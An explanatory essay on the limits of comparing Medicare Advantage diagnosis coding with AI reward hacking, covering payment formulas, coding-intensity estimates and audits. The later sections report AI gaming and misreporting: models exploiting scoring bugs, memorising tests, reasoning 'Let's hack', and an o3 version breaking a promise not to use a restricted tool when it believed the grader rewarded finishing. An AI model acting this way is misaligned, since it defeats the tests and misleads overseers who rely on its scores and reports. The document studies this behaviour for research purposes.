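# Limits of Medicare Advantage Coding as an Analogy for AI Reward Hacking

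## What are Medicare Advantage coding and AI reward hacking, and why are they compared?

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. In the part called Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per enrollee, adjusted for how sick the enrollee appears. In traditional Medicare, also called fee-for-service Medicare, it pays doctors and hospitals for each service. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, says in its yearly status report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that about 34.9 million people were in Medicare Advantage in 2025, or 55 percent of those eligible. It projects that insurers will receive $615 billion for enrollees in 2026.

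Coding means turning a doctor's notes into standard diagnosis codes. Medicare pays insurers more when they report more diagnoses, so insurers have a reason to look for more, and they use both people and software to do it.

In machine learning, reward hacking is when a trained AI system gets a high reward or score without doing the intended task. In both Medicare Advantage coding and reward hacking, a number stands in for something harder to measure, and the number rises without a corresponding change in what it represents. People who work on AI safety have noticed this similarity. How much they can learn from it depends on the details of each case, including the role of money.

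### How a diagnosis becomes money

If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for everyone, insurers would profit from healthy enrollees, lose money on sick ones, and design their plans to attract the healthy. Risk adjustment is meant to remove that incentive. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) explains that an insurer paid each person's expected cost has no reason to avoid the chronically ill. But the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and sets the payment formula, cannot observe anyone's health directly, so it has to infer health from diagnoses submitted by the insurer.

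After a doctor sees a patient and writes notes, billing staff turn the notes into a claim with diagnosis codes and send it to the insurer. The insurer pays the claim, gathers each enrollee's codes and submits them to CMS. CMS sorts the codes into condition categories, which are groups of clinically similar diagnoses with similar costs. The current model maps 7,770 codes to 115 categories that count for payment, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*. Related categories form a hierarchy in which only the most severe one counts. A second code for an illness already on file may therefore add nothing to the payment, while the first code for a new illness can add thousands of dollars.

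Each category has a weight. CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Manual* (2014) describes where the weights come from. The agency takes people in traditional Medicare and runs a regression of their total spending in one year on their demographic facts and their diagnoses from the year before. The regression yields a dollar figure for each condition, the extra spending that goes with it, and CMS divides that figure by average spending. A weight of 0.30 thus means that the condition goes with extra costs of 30 percent of the average person's. Add up an enrollee's weights, including those for age, sex and similar facts, and the result is the raw risk score. The final risk score, after two corrections, scales the insurer's payment:

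payment = base rate × (raw score ÷ normalization factor) × (1 − coding adjustment)

The base rate depends on the county and on the insurer's bid. The normalization factor corrects for the rise in average scores in traditional Medicare as the population and its doctors' coding habits change. Under the current model, the average rose from 0.992 in 2022 to 1.045 in 2025. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) fits a straight line through those four years and extends it to 2027, which gives 1.079. Dividing by that number brings the average in traditional Medicare back to 1.0. Because Medicare Advantage enrollees receive more diagnoses than they would in traditional Medicare, the coding adjustment then cuts their scores by another 5.9 percent, the smallest cut the law permits.

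Take an illustrative base rate of $12,000 a year and a diagnosis with a weight of 0.30:

$12,000 × (0.30 ÷ 1.079) × (1 − 0.059) ≈ $3,140

Without the corrections, the diagnosis would bring $3,600. Normalization removes about $264 of that, and the coding adjustment removes about another $197. Both corrections are percentages, so they reduce the payment for a new diagnosis but don't eliminate it.

CSSC Operations' *Risk Adjustment Methodology* (2021), a training course for insurers, calculates the payment for an example patient using the weights of an older model. "Mr. Carter" is 81, lives at home and has both Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. His demographic weight is 0.803. Uncomplicated diabetes adds 0.107 and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, adds 0.430, for a raw score of 1.340. After the 2022 normalization factor of 1.118 and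 the same 5.9 percent adjustment, his final score is 1.128. On a $12,000 base, his insurer would receive $13,536. If his file omitted the lung disease, the insurer would receive $9,192, even though his health and the cost of his care would be the same.

Diagnoses from 2026 determine payments for 2027, and a diagnosis counts only if it came from a face-to-face visit, which can be by video but not by phone. If nobody records a chronic illness in 2026, it drops out of the 2027 score, even if the patient has had it for twenty years. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit their data, so they have time to search existing medical records for diagnoses not yet reported to CMS. These searches, done by people or software, are called chart reviews. Some produce an unlinked chart review record, which reports a diagnosis without linking it to a specific medical visit or service.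 Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), unlinked records stop counting toward risk scores in 2027, except for people who have switched from one Medicare Advantage insurer to another. Chart reviews linked to a visit still count.

All of this rests on an assumption, spelled out by Geruso and Layton, that a person's diagnoses do not depend on which plan the person has joined. The assumption is false, because Medicare Advantage records more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. MedPAC projects that this gap will add $22 billion to payments in 2026, even after the coding adjustment.

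This gap is called coding intensity, whatever its cause. Some of it comes from more thorough record-keeping, since doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to write down every condition. Some of it comes from upcoding, which means reporting diagnoses that are false, exaggerated or unsupported by the medical record. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" much more loosely, for everything from diagnostic services that patients value to outright fraud, so their paper's title is less of an accusation than it sounds. The difference between thorough record-keeping and upcoding matters for the comparison with AI, because adding an accurate diagnosis that a doctor forgot to code is a poor example of gaming.

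### Proxies, specification gaming and reward hacking

A risk score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. CMS wants to pay according to the care people will need, which nobody can measure in advance, so it pays according to a prediction built from diagnosis codes. Engineers who train AI systems similarly cannot directly measure "good software" or "a clean house", so they pick something they can count.

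Specification gaming is when any agent satisfies a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with cases as different as a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and ignores the track, and universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a trained AI system.

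Suppose engineers train a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, and reward it whenever its code passes a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that sorts lists, the agent could write one that recognises the five lists used in the tests and returns five stored answers. This function would pass every test but fail to sort other lists. It would also earn as much reward as a real sorting function. If the engineers use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they have earned more reward, training would make the agent more likely to store answers again.

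*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives an older example, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess might close its eyes. The paper connects such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A designer picks an objective that correlates well with the task, and the correlation breaks down when something optimizes the objective hard. The Medicare weights fit this description fairly well, because CMS estimates them in traditional Medicare, where most payments do not depend on diagnoses, and then applies them to insurers whose payments do.

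### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It needs the notion of a policy, the rule, learned or chosen, by which an agent picks its actions. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect, and suppose there are two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

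J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true objective.

Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the robot gets reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot gets equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, the proxy is still incomplete, but no set of rooms scores higher on it than another set the owner would prefer.

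Suppose an insurer has 1,000 enrollees and a fixed sum to spend. Under a care policy, it hires nurses to visit people with heart failure. The visits prevent 40 hospital stays and find no new diagnoses. Under a chart policy, it spends the same sum searching old records, finds 300 unreported diagnoses with a weight of 0.30 each, and changes nobody's treatment. Medicare's payment is the proxy, and the enrollees' health is the true objective. Switching from the care policy to the chart policy raises the payment by about $942,000 (300 × $3,140) but leads to 40 more hospital stays, so the payment formula is hackable under the definition.

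All 300 diagnoses could be accurate, since the definition does not require anyone to lie. But someone has to decide what the two functions are, and both choices in this example can be disputed. An insurer cares about profit, not payment, and it keeps what it saves on hospital bills. If a stay costs $25,000, the 40 avoided stays save $1 million, which makes the care policy better for profit as well as health and removes the conflict between these two policies. As for the true objective, the official purpose of risk adjustment is accurate payment, and by that standard the chart policy does harm only if the 300 people cost less than their new scores predict.

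There is also a mathematical reason not to make too much of the label. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in their sense, and Medicare's almost certainly is too. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. If the set of policies is finite and the policies behave differently, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

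Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They wanted to separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal, and to set a threshold below which the outcome counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition in a version that requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy (a baseline way of behaving). The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the baseline.

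The natural baseline for Medicare is care and coding in traditional Medicare. The question is then whether an insurer that maximized its risk scores would leave people worse off than traditional Medicare does. Algebra cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whose welfare the true objective includes. The higher payments help fund extra benefits that enrollees like, while taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums cover the cost.

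### Why the comparison comes so easily

Both definitions compare policies, and neither specifies who is optimizing or how. Skalse and colleagues left this out deliberately because they wanted a guarantee that would hold however the optimization was done. They had algorithms in mind, but the inequality can also be satisfied by a finance director who moves money from nurses to chart reviewers, just as it can by a training run that shifts a model from solving problems to memorizing tests. People who know the definition will therefore start to see reward hacking in tax returns, school league tables and hospital bills.

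Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the connection in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, which lists the growth of Medicare Advantage risk scores as a case of "Goodhart-style drift", alongside English hospitals' responses to waiting-time targets. They built a simulated hospital in which each patient has a true complexity, which determines the care the patient needs, and a coded complexity, which determines the bill. Recoding is profitable because it can raise the bill without changing the care the patient needs. The simulated providers are formulas for how medical staff respond to incentives, not language models, so the paper uses AI vocabulary for behaviour that no trained system produced.

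In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations resemble reward functions because both define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions while only partly specifying their purpose. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model inside simulated rule systems, 32 of which they reconstructed from real regulations with the historical fixes removed. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered about 61 percent of those that the fixes had closed. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage. They also studied a trained system working on human rules, which should not be treated as equivalent to an insurance company or a coding agent that games its own tests.

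*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines reward hacking more narrowly. In the paper, the term typically refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, which is one subset of a larger category that includes systems mixing human and algorithmic behaviour. Medicare Advantage coding belongs to the larger category.

People who compare Medicare Advantage coding to AI reward hacking may be making any of several claims, which need very different amounts of support. The most modest use of the comparison is to show newcomers how a score can rise while the thing it is meant to measure stays the same. An insurer that earns $3,140 from a line in an old chart is one such illustration, and it only has to be clear and true to serve that purpose.

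Medicare Advantage coding shows that a proxy can fail at great expense, even when a regulator is watching and knows about the problem. This single case does not show that most proxies fail, or that they fail badly, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues had already established that proxies can fail.

A much larger claim is that insurers' behavior is evidence of how AI systems come to game their rewards, such as when the gaming starts or what happens after someone closes a loophole. That could be right, but it needs an argument that the two processes work alike. The shared definition isn't enough because it doesn't describe how either process works.

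Finally, the case might serve as a model for correction pressure, meaning anything that makes gaming a measure less rewarding or removes the behaviour. CMS can cut payments, stop counting certain records, and run Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits, which check a sample of reported diagnoses against medical records. An engineer who wanted to adapt one of these remedies for AI would need to know why it works on insurers in the cases where it does. An audit that ends in a demand for repayment, for example, puts pressure on an insurer because the insurer wants to keep its money.

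## How much of the extra coding is gaming?

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay 14 percent more, or about $76 billion, for Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2026 than it would if the same people were in traditional Medicare. The commission attributes most of the difference, $57 billion or roughly 11 percent, to favorable selection, which happens when people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely than others to join Medicare Advantage. It attributes $22 billion, or roughly 4 percent, to coding intensity, meaning the extra diagnoses that plans record. These add up to slightly more than the total because, without either effect, Medicare Advantage would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

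Only the $22 billion belongs in a comparison with reward hacking. Suppose two people have the same diagnoses, but one avoids doctors. If she joins Medicare Advantage, Medicare will overpay her insurer even if it reports the same diagnoses she had before. An insurer can encourage this by designing benefits that appeal to people like her. One could fairly call that gaming too, but the insurer would be choosing its customers rather than raising anyone's risk score. The closest AI equivalent is a model that gets a high mark because someone gave it easy questions.

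### How MedPAC estimates selection and coding

To estimate selection, MedPAC looks at people who switched from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage. In their last year before switching, Medicare paid their bills directly, so the commission knows what they cost. It compares that with what the payment formula would have predicted:

selection percentage = actual spending ÷ (average local spending × risk score)

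Here "average local spending" is the cost of a person in the same county with a risk score of 1.0. If that is $12,000, someone with a score of 1.2 has a predicted cost of $14,400. If she actually cost $13,104, her selection percentage is 91, which is also the average MedPAC found across all enrollees in 2023. Paying $100 for someone who would have cost $91 means overpaying by about 10 percent.

People whose medical spending is unusually low one year tend to move back toward the average, so a figure from the year before someone switched goes out of date. MedPAC allows for this by matching each switcher to people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The matches have the same starting percentage, die at about the same time and, in most cases, have the same Medicaid status. MedPAC assumes that the switcher's percentage would have changed as theirs did.

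Only 26 percent of enrollees in 2023 had enough history in traditional Medicare for this calculation, which is its main weakness. Another 39 percent had switched but left too little data, and 35 percent joined Medicare Advantage as soon as they became eligible for Medicare. MedPAC assigns these people the average for switchers who joined in the same year and have similar mortality and Medicaid status. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* identifies this kind of step as a likely reason its own estimate differs, since any other difference between switchers and non-switchers that affects spending can change the result substantially. In MedPAC's defence, two recent studies of people who joined as soon as they were eligible found even more favorable selection than MedPAC finds among switchers.

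Coding needs another method, because once people are in Medicare Advantage, nobody can observe which diagnoses they would have received in traditional Medicare. MedPAC compares the average risk scores of the two populations after accounting for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether people live in an institution. It assumes that demographically similar groups are about equally sick, and it attributes any remaining difference to coding. For 2026 it projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be 10.3 percent too high before the coding adjustment. The adjustment of 5.9 percent then leaves them about 4 percent too high:

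1.103 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.038

To remove the whole difference, CMS would have to cut scores by 9.3 percent.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that higher scores come from coding and not from worse health, which MedPAC (2026) lists as a limitation in a conference poster. If Medicare Advantage enrollees are sicker than their demographics suggest, the estimate counts some of their illness as coding, and if they are healthier, it misses some of the coding.

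Some evidence suggests the assumption isn't badly wrong. When MedPAC added more characteristics to the comparison, the overall result hardly changed. Researchers who used other methods found slightly larger differences than MedPAC did. For example, one group that followed people who switched into Medicare Advantage estimated a difference of 18.6 percent for 2021. Coding also varied widely among the ten largest insurers in 2024, from about 8 percent below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. Differences in enrollees' health could explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

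MedPAC also checks its total against insurers' bids, in which they state what they expect to spend. If selection and coding made no difference, the bids would imply that insurers spend 28 percent less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. Three recent studies found savings of only 12 to 16 percent. Accounting for selection and coding lowers the implied savings to 18 percent, which is much more plausible because it is closer to what the studies found.

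### Geruso and Layton's county test

Geruso and Layton compared whole counties, counting everyone in either part of Medicare, so they didn't have to assume that the two populations are equally healthy. When some residents move from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage, the county still has the same people with the same illnesses, so its average risk score should not change. If the average rises as more people move, and nothing else has changed, Medicare Advantage must be recording more diagnoses for the same people.

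Suppose the share of a county's residents in Medicare Advantage rises from 20 to 40 percent, and the county's average risk score rises from 1.000 to 1.012. One-fifth of the residents moved, so their scores must have risen by an average of 0.012 ÷ 0.2 = 0.06, or about 6 percent. Favorable selection cannot produce this rise, because if only the healthiest people move, traditional Medicare looks sicker and Medicare Advantage looks healthier, but the county's average stays the same.

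The real result was about that size. According to MedPAC's summary of the 2020 version of the study, risk scores grew about 6 percent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined Medicare Advantage, and about 2 percent faster in the second. The first version dates from 2015, so insurers opened a gap before today's language models existed, though AI may have widened it since. The test can't show whether the additional diagnoses were true.

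### The dispute over the size of the gap

In January 2026, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, a group that includes CMS leaders, published *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*, which estimated the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the coding adjustment. In *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*, a memo for the Medicare Advantage advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) compared this with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10 percent and concluded that MedPAC had greatly exaggerated the problem.

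But the two numbers are based on different risk models. MedPAC's 10 percent is an estimate for 2022, when CMS was still using an older model. CMS has since phased in a new one, V28, which drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to exploit. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that Albanese and colleagues used 2022 data to calculate how large the difference would have been under V28. In their calculation, the new model cut the difference roughly in half, and the coding adjustment removed most of the rest.

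The calculation assumes that insurers would have reported the same diagnoses under either model. But in 2022 they were working with the old model and had little reason to look for the diagnoses that pay best under V28. Adler and colleagues therefore think the result probably overstates how much V28 will achieve in practice.

With V28 fully in force, MedPAC's estimate for 2026 is 4 percent, so the remaining disagreement is about two percentage points. Part of that gap may be due to the passage of time. MedPAC found about the same uncorrected difference in 2022 and 2023, and then growth of 0.7 points a year under the old model. As a rough calculation, adding three years of such growth to 1.5 or 2 points gives roughly 4. Ippolito recounted on a Health Affairs podcast (2026) that Michael Chernew, who chairs MedPAC, and his colleagues have also argued that the two estimates are largely consistent.

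MedPAC's estimate could still be wrong. In March 2025, MedPAC projected coding intensity of 16.4 percent for that year, before the coding adjustment. A year later, with new data and a small change of method, it lowered the figure to 12.5 percent. Its 2026 estimate is projected from a single year of V28 data and doesn't explicitly account for insurers adapting to the new model.

Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, expect insurers to adapt because insurers have done so before. The coding adjustment reached its current 5.9 percent in 2018. In 2018 and 2019, coding added about 4 percent to payments after the adjustment, the same as projected for 2026. By 2022 it added about 10 percent.

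AHIP, the insurers' trade group, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS showed its disagreement with MedPAC by keeping the coding adjustment at the legal minimum. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since 2014, including the years when MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity rose from 12 to 17 percent, so the choice is poor evidence about the size of the gap.

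Buck also cites an industry report that a change in MedPAC's method nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments for 2024, although the programme had not changed. That is a good reason to treat the 14 percent with some caution. Her complaint that MedPAC ignores the value of Medicare Advantage is less relevant. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry*, MedPAC estimates how much more Medicare spends on Medicare Advantage enrollees, which is a separate question from whether the money is well spent.

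### Which extra diagnoses count as gaming

Even if everyone agreed on the 4 percent, they could still disagree about how much of it is gaming. Some extra diagnoses are false or unsupported by the medical record. Some are true but irrelevant to the patient's care. Others are true and belong in the record, but a doctor in traditional Medicare would probably have left them out.

False and unsupported diagnoses are the least controversial, at least in principle. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M* describes a clear example. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, reviewed the records of 97 enrollees whose insurers had reported an acute stroke. In each case a doctor's record listed the stroke, but no hospital had reported one that year. None of the 97 diagnoses was supported. The inspector general estimated that such diagnoses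 led to $462 million in potential overpayments in 2021.

In September 2026 the inspector general released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, plans of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that both plans frequently exaggerated how sick their members were. Together the plans overcharged the government by almost $180 million over two years.

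An earlier audit of HumanaChoice shows how auditors estimate a total like this from a sample (Commins, 2022, *HHS-OIG says Humana's MA Plan Overcharged $34.4M*). They chose nine groups of high-risk diagnoses and randomly sampled 270 cases from them. Medical records failed to support 207 cases, or about 77 percent. These cases accounted for $574,430 in overpayments, from which the auditors extrapolated a total of $34.4 million for 2016 and 2017. HumanaChoice "strongly disagreed".

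HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025), which covers a Humana plan in Louisiana, explains that audits in its series target codes with a higher risk of error. Because auditors look where mistakes are common, the 77 percent figure does not mean that 77 percent of all diagnoses are unsupported.

We also can't subtract the audit totals from the $22 billion, because MedPAC says the overlap between the two is unknown. If doctors in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare report an unsupported diagnosis equally often, it leads to overpayment but doesn't add to coding intensity. An unsupported diagnosis can also be correct, if the patient has the illness but the doctor wrote a poor note. And a clerk who picks the wrong code by accident isn't gaming. The case for gaming is stronger when an insurer searches for missing diagnoses but never checks the ones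 it has already submitted, as several lawsuits allege.

Diagnoses that are true but irrelevant to care are much harder to classify. Suppose an insurer reports vascular disease for an 80-year-old man who has it, but nobody treats it or changes his care because of it. Medicare still pays an extra $3,620 for the diagnosis, at the 2022 rates MedPAC uses in an example.

MedPAC searched 2022 records for conditions that no doctor or hospital had reported treating that year. It found 5.7 million that appeared only on a health risk assessment, a check-up that sometimes relies on what patients say about themselves, and 9.0 million that appeared only in a chart review. Together these brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, and MedPAC concludes that they account for about half of all coding intensity. Some will be false and others will be conditions that a doctor treated but left off the claim, so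 not all of them are true but irrelevant.

A study that MedPAC cites gives another reason to doubt that the additional diagnoses reflect additional illness. It tracked patients whose doctors had joined corporate primary care practices. Among those in Medicare Advantage, risk scores were 25 percent higher two years after the doctor joined and 35 percent higher after five. Neither their use of care nor the risk scores calculated from their prescriptions increased to match.

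MedPAC thinks that a diagnosis from a health risk assessment should not count toward payment unless a later visit confirms that someone is managing the condition. An insurer could say that the rules ask for accurate diagnoses and that it supplied them. An accurate diagnosis of this kind best fits the definition of specification gaming, because the insurer satisfies the stated rule in a way that its designers did not intend. A false diagnosis breaks the rule, although the payment formula treats it the same as an accurate one until someone checks.

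When an insurer reports a true diagnosis that traditional Medicare failed to record, it would be odd to accuse the insurer of gaming. But Medicare still overpays, and the reason is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare would each cost $10,000 a year, but 200 of them have a condition that adds $3,000. Doctors record the condition for only 100 of the 200. The 900 people without a recorded diagnosis then cost $10,333 each on average, because 100 of them have the condition. The 100 people with a recorded diagnosis cost $13,000 each. A regression on these data would give a base payment of $10,333 and an additional payment of $2,667 for the condition.

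Suppose an insurer enrolls 1,000 people just like them and correctly records all 200 cases. Medicare pays the insurer $10,866,667, but the enrollees would cost $10,600,000 in traditional Medicare. MedPAC counts this overpayment of about 2.5 percent as coding intensity, even though every diagnosis is true.

One study in MedPAC's review used laboratory tests and medical records, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Another study found that Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often and a middle stage of kidney disease 56 percent more often. If the two populations are equally sick, either Medicare Advantage reports too many cases or traditional Medicare reports too few, and the test results don't show which. Under-reporting could explain the gap in obesity, since a busy doctor might leave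 it off a bill.

How much of the $22 billion counts as gaming therefore depends on who defines it. An auditor would include only diagnoses that the medical record does not support. MedPAC's position on health risk assessments suggests a broader definition that also includes true diagnoses that play no part in a patient's care. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* describes the payment system as an incentive to "game" the model by overreporting conditions. Correa and Patil argue that insurers are responding to the incentives as one would expect, and say they intend no "moral critique". Nobody has good enough data to divide the money among the three kinds of diagnosis, and MedPAC says that in many cases the causes are impossible to separate.

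### Checking the true result

Nobody can look up a person's true risk score. Researchers have to infer it from data such as age, prescriptions or laboratory results, and they disagree about how well these substitutes work. To settle the matter for one enrollee, they would have to observe her in traditional Medicare during the same year she spent in Medicare Advantage, which is impossible.

Gaming is much easier to measure in many tests of AI systems. If an engineer suspects that a sorting function has memorized the five lists in its tests, she can run it on a thousand new lists and count how many come out in order. She doesn't have to estimate what would have happened under a different payment system. With enough new lists, she can measure the gap between the test score and real performance very precisely, whereas MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity for 2025 changed by almost four percentage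 points in one year.

This advantage disappears when the task is to give helpful advice or write a fair summary, because people can disagree about whether the system succeeded. An engineer who rewards a model for advice that users rate highly may see the ratings rise and be unable to tell whether the advice has improved, which would put her in a position fairly close to MedPAC's.

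## How does a trained AI system come to game its own reward?

A coding model can learn to store the answers to its tests through reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps. The model attempts a task many times, choosing its actions partly at random. A program, or sometimes another model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

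### A worked example

Suppose a coding model has only two ways to handle a task. It can try to solve the problem honestly, which earns 0.4 on average because the problems are hard and most attempts fail. Or it can game the tests, which earns 0.9 on average. At the start it games the tests in 1 percent of attempts. A simple rule for the update is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In practice, you multiply each probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The first update gives

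honest: 0.99 × exp(0.4) ≈ 1.477
gaming: 0.01 × exp(0.9) ≈ 0.0246

After rescaling, gaming has gone from 1 percent to 1.64 percent, which nobody would notice. But every update multiplies the odds of gaming by the same factor, exp(0.9 − 0.4) ≈ 1.65, so after n updates

odds of gaming = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × exp(0.5 × n)

The table shows twenty updates calculated with this formula. The last column is based on the assumption that an honest attempt solves the problem 40 percent of the time and that gaming never does.

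| Updates | Attempts that game the tests | Average reward | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.45 | 35.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 0.87 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.2% |

An engineer who watched only the average reward would think that training was going very well.

The starting rate matters less than the difference between the two rewards. Even if the model gamed the tests only once in a million attempts at first, gaming would pass 50 percent after 28 updates. If honest work earned 0.8, gaming would need 46 updates to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, but it would need only six on an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing. If honest work earned more than 0.9, gaming would die out.

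A starting rate of exactly zero stays at zero, however, because the algorithm can only strengthen what the model has tried. Real training also uses a limited number of attempts, so luck affects when the process begins. At a 1 percent rate, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 47 percent chance of containing at least one that games the tests. And all of a real model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, rather than on two separate probabilities, so an update on one task can change what it does on others.

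This calculation doesn't depend on the model's goals. The model needs no information about the reward, because the training algorithm applies it from outside after each attempt is over. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test program to skip difficult tests. The model could learn this as a narrow habit without reasoning about its reward. By contrast, an insurer that hires chart reviewers knows the payment formula.

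*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stranger case. OpenAI wanted to give its models more personality, so it built a scoring model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with those scores learned to mention them, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up bringing up goblins far too often. It would be odd to explain this by saying that ChatGPT had worked out how to get higher scores.

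### Models that know what the user wants

The habit explanation looks less complete for recent models, which often understand the task. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task setup to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not approve.

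METR also tried changing the instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. Under the original prompt, 80 percent of runs involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70 percent, as did a plea to avoid shortcuts because the code would help Alzheimer's research. When METR asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent.

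METR concludes that the models seem misaligned with the user's goals. That may be right, but a strong habit could produce much the same results. Training may have rewarded a model for giving sensible answers about cheating in conversation and, separately, for passing tests by any means. One extra sentence in the prompt might not overcome that habit.

Better evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training, which identified what the tests would check, proposed skipping the real work and included the words "Let's hack." In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero also summarises, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

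A model that reasons in this way can work out what the grader checks and devise a trick from that, rather than finding one by chance. If the trick succeeds, training strengthens the reasoning as well as the trick. Reasoning about the grader helps with nearly every task, unlike a stored list of five answers for a single task.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, call this tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. It won't necessarily hack anything, because it may believe that the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers measured the tendency by changing models' beliefs about the grader and checking whether their behaviour changed.

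The researchers began with a harmless choice in the programming language Python, where a programmer can often write the same operation as a "list comprehension" or a "for-loop". They trained a model on invented articles and textbooks that described graders as rewarding comprehensions. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it might be producing what it has learned the grader rewards. But it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or reading so much about them might simply have made it more likely to write them.

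To deal with this, the documents also described another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that wanted the opposite. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate of comprehensions when the other authority favours them

As an invented example, if one copy wrote comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Both copies have read a great deal about comprehensions, so the effect of familiarity should roughly cancel out.

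The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

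The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. This made little difference to the early version of o3, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it thought the grader rewarded.

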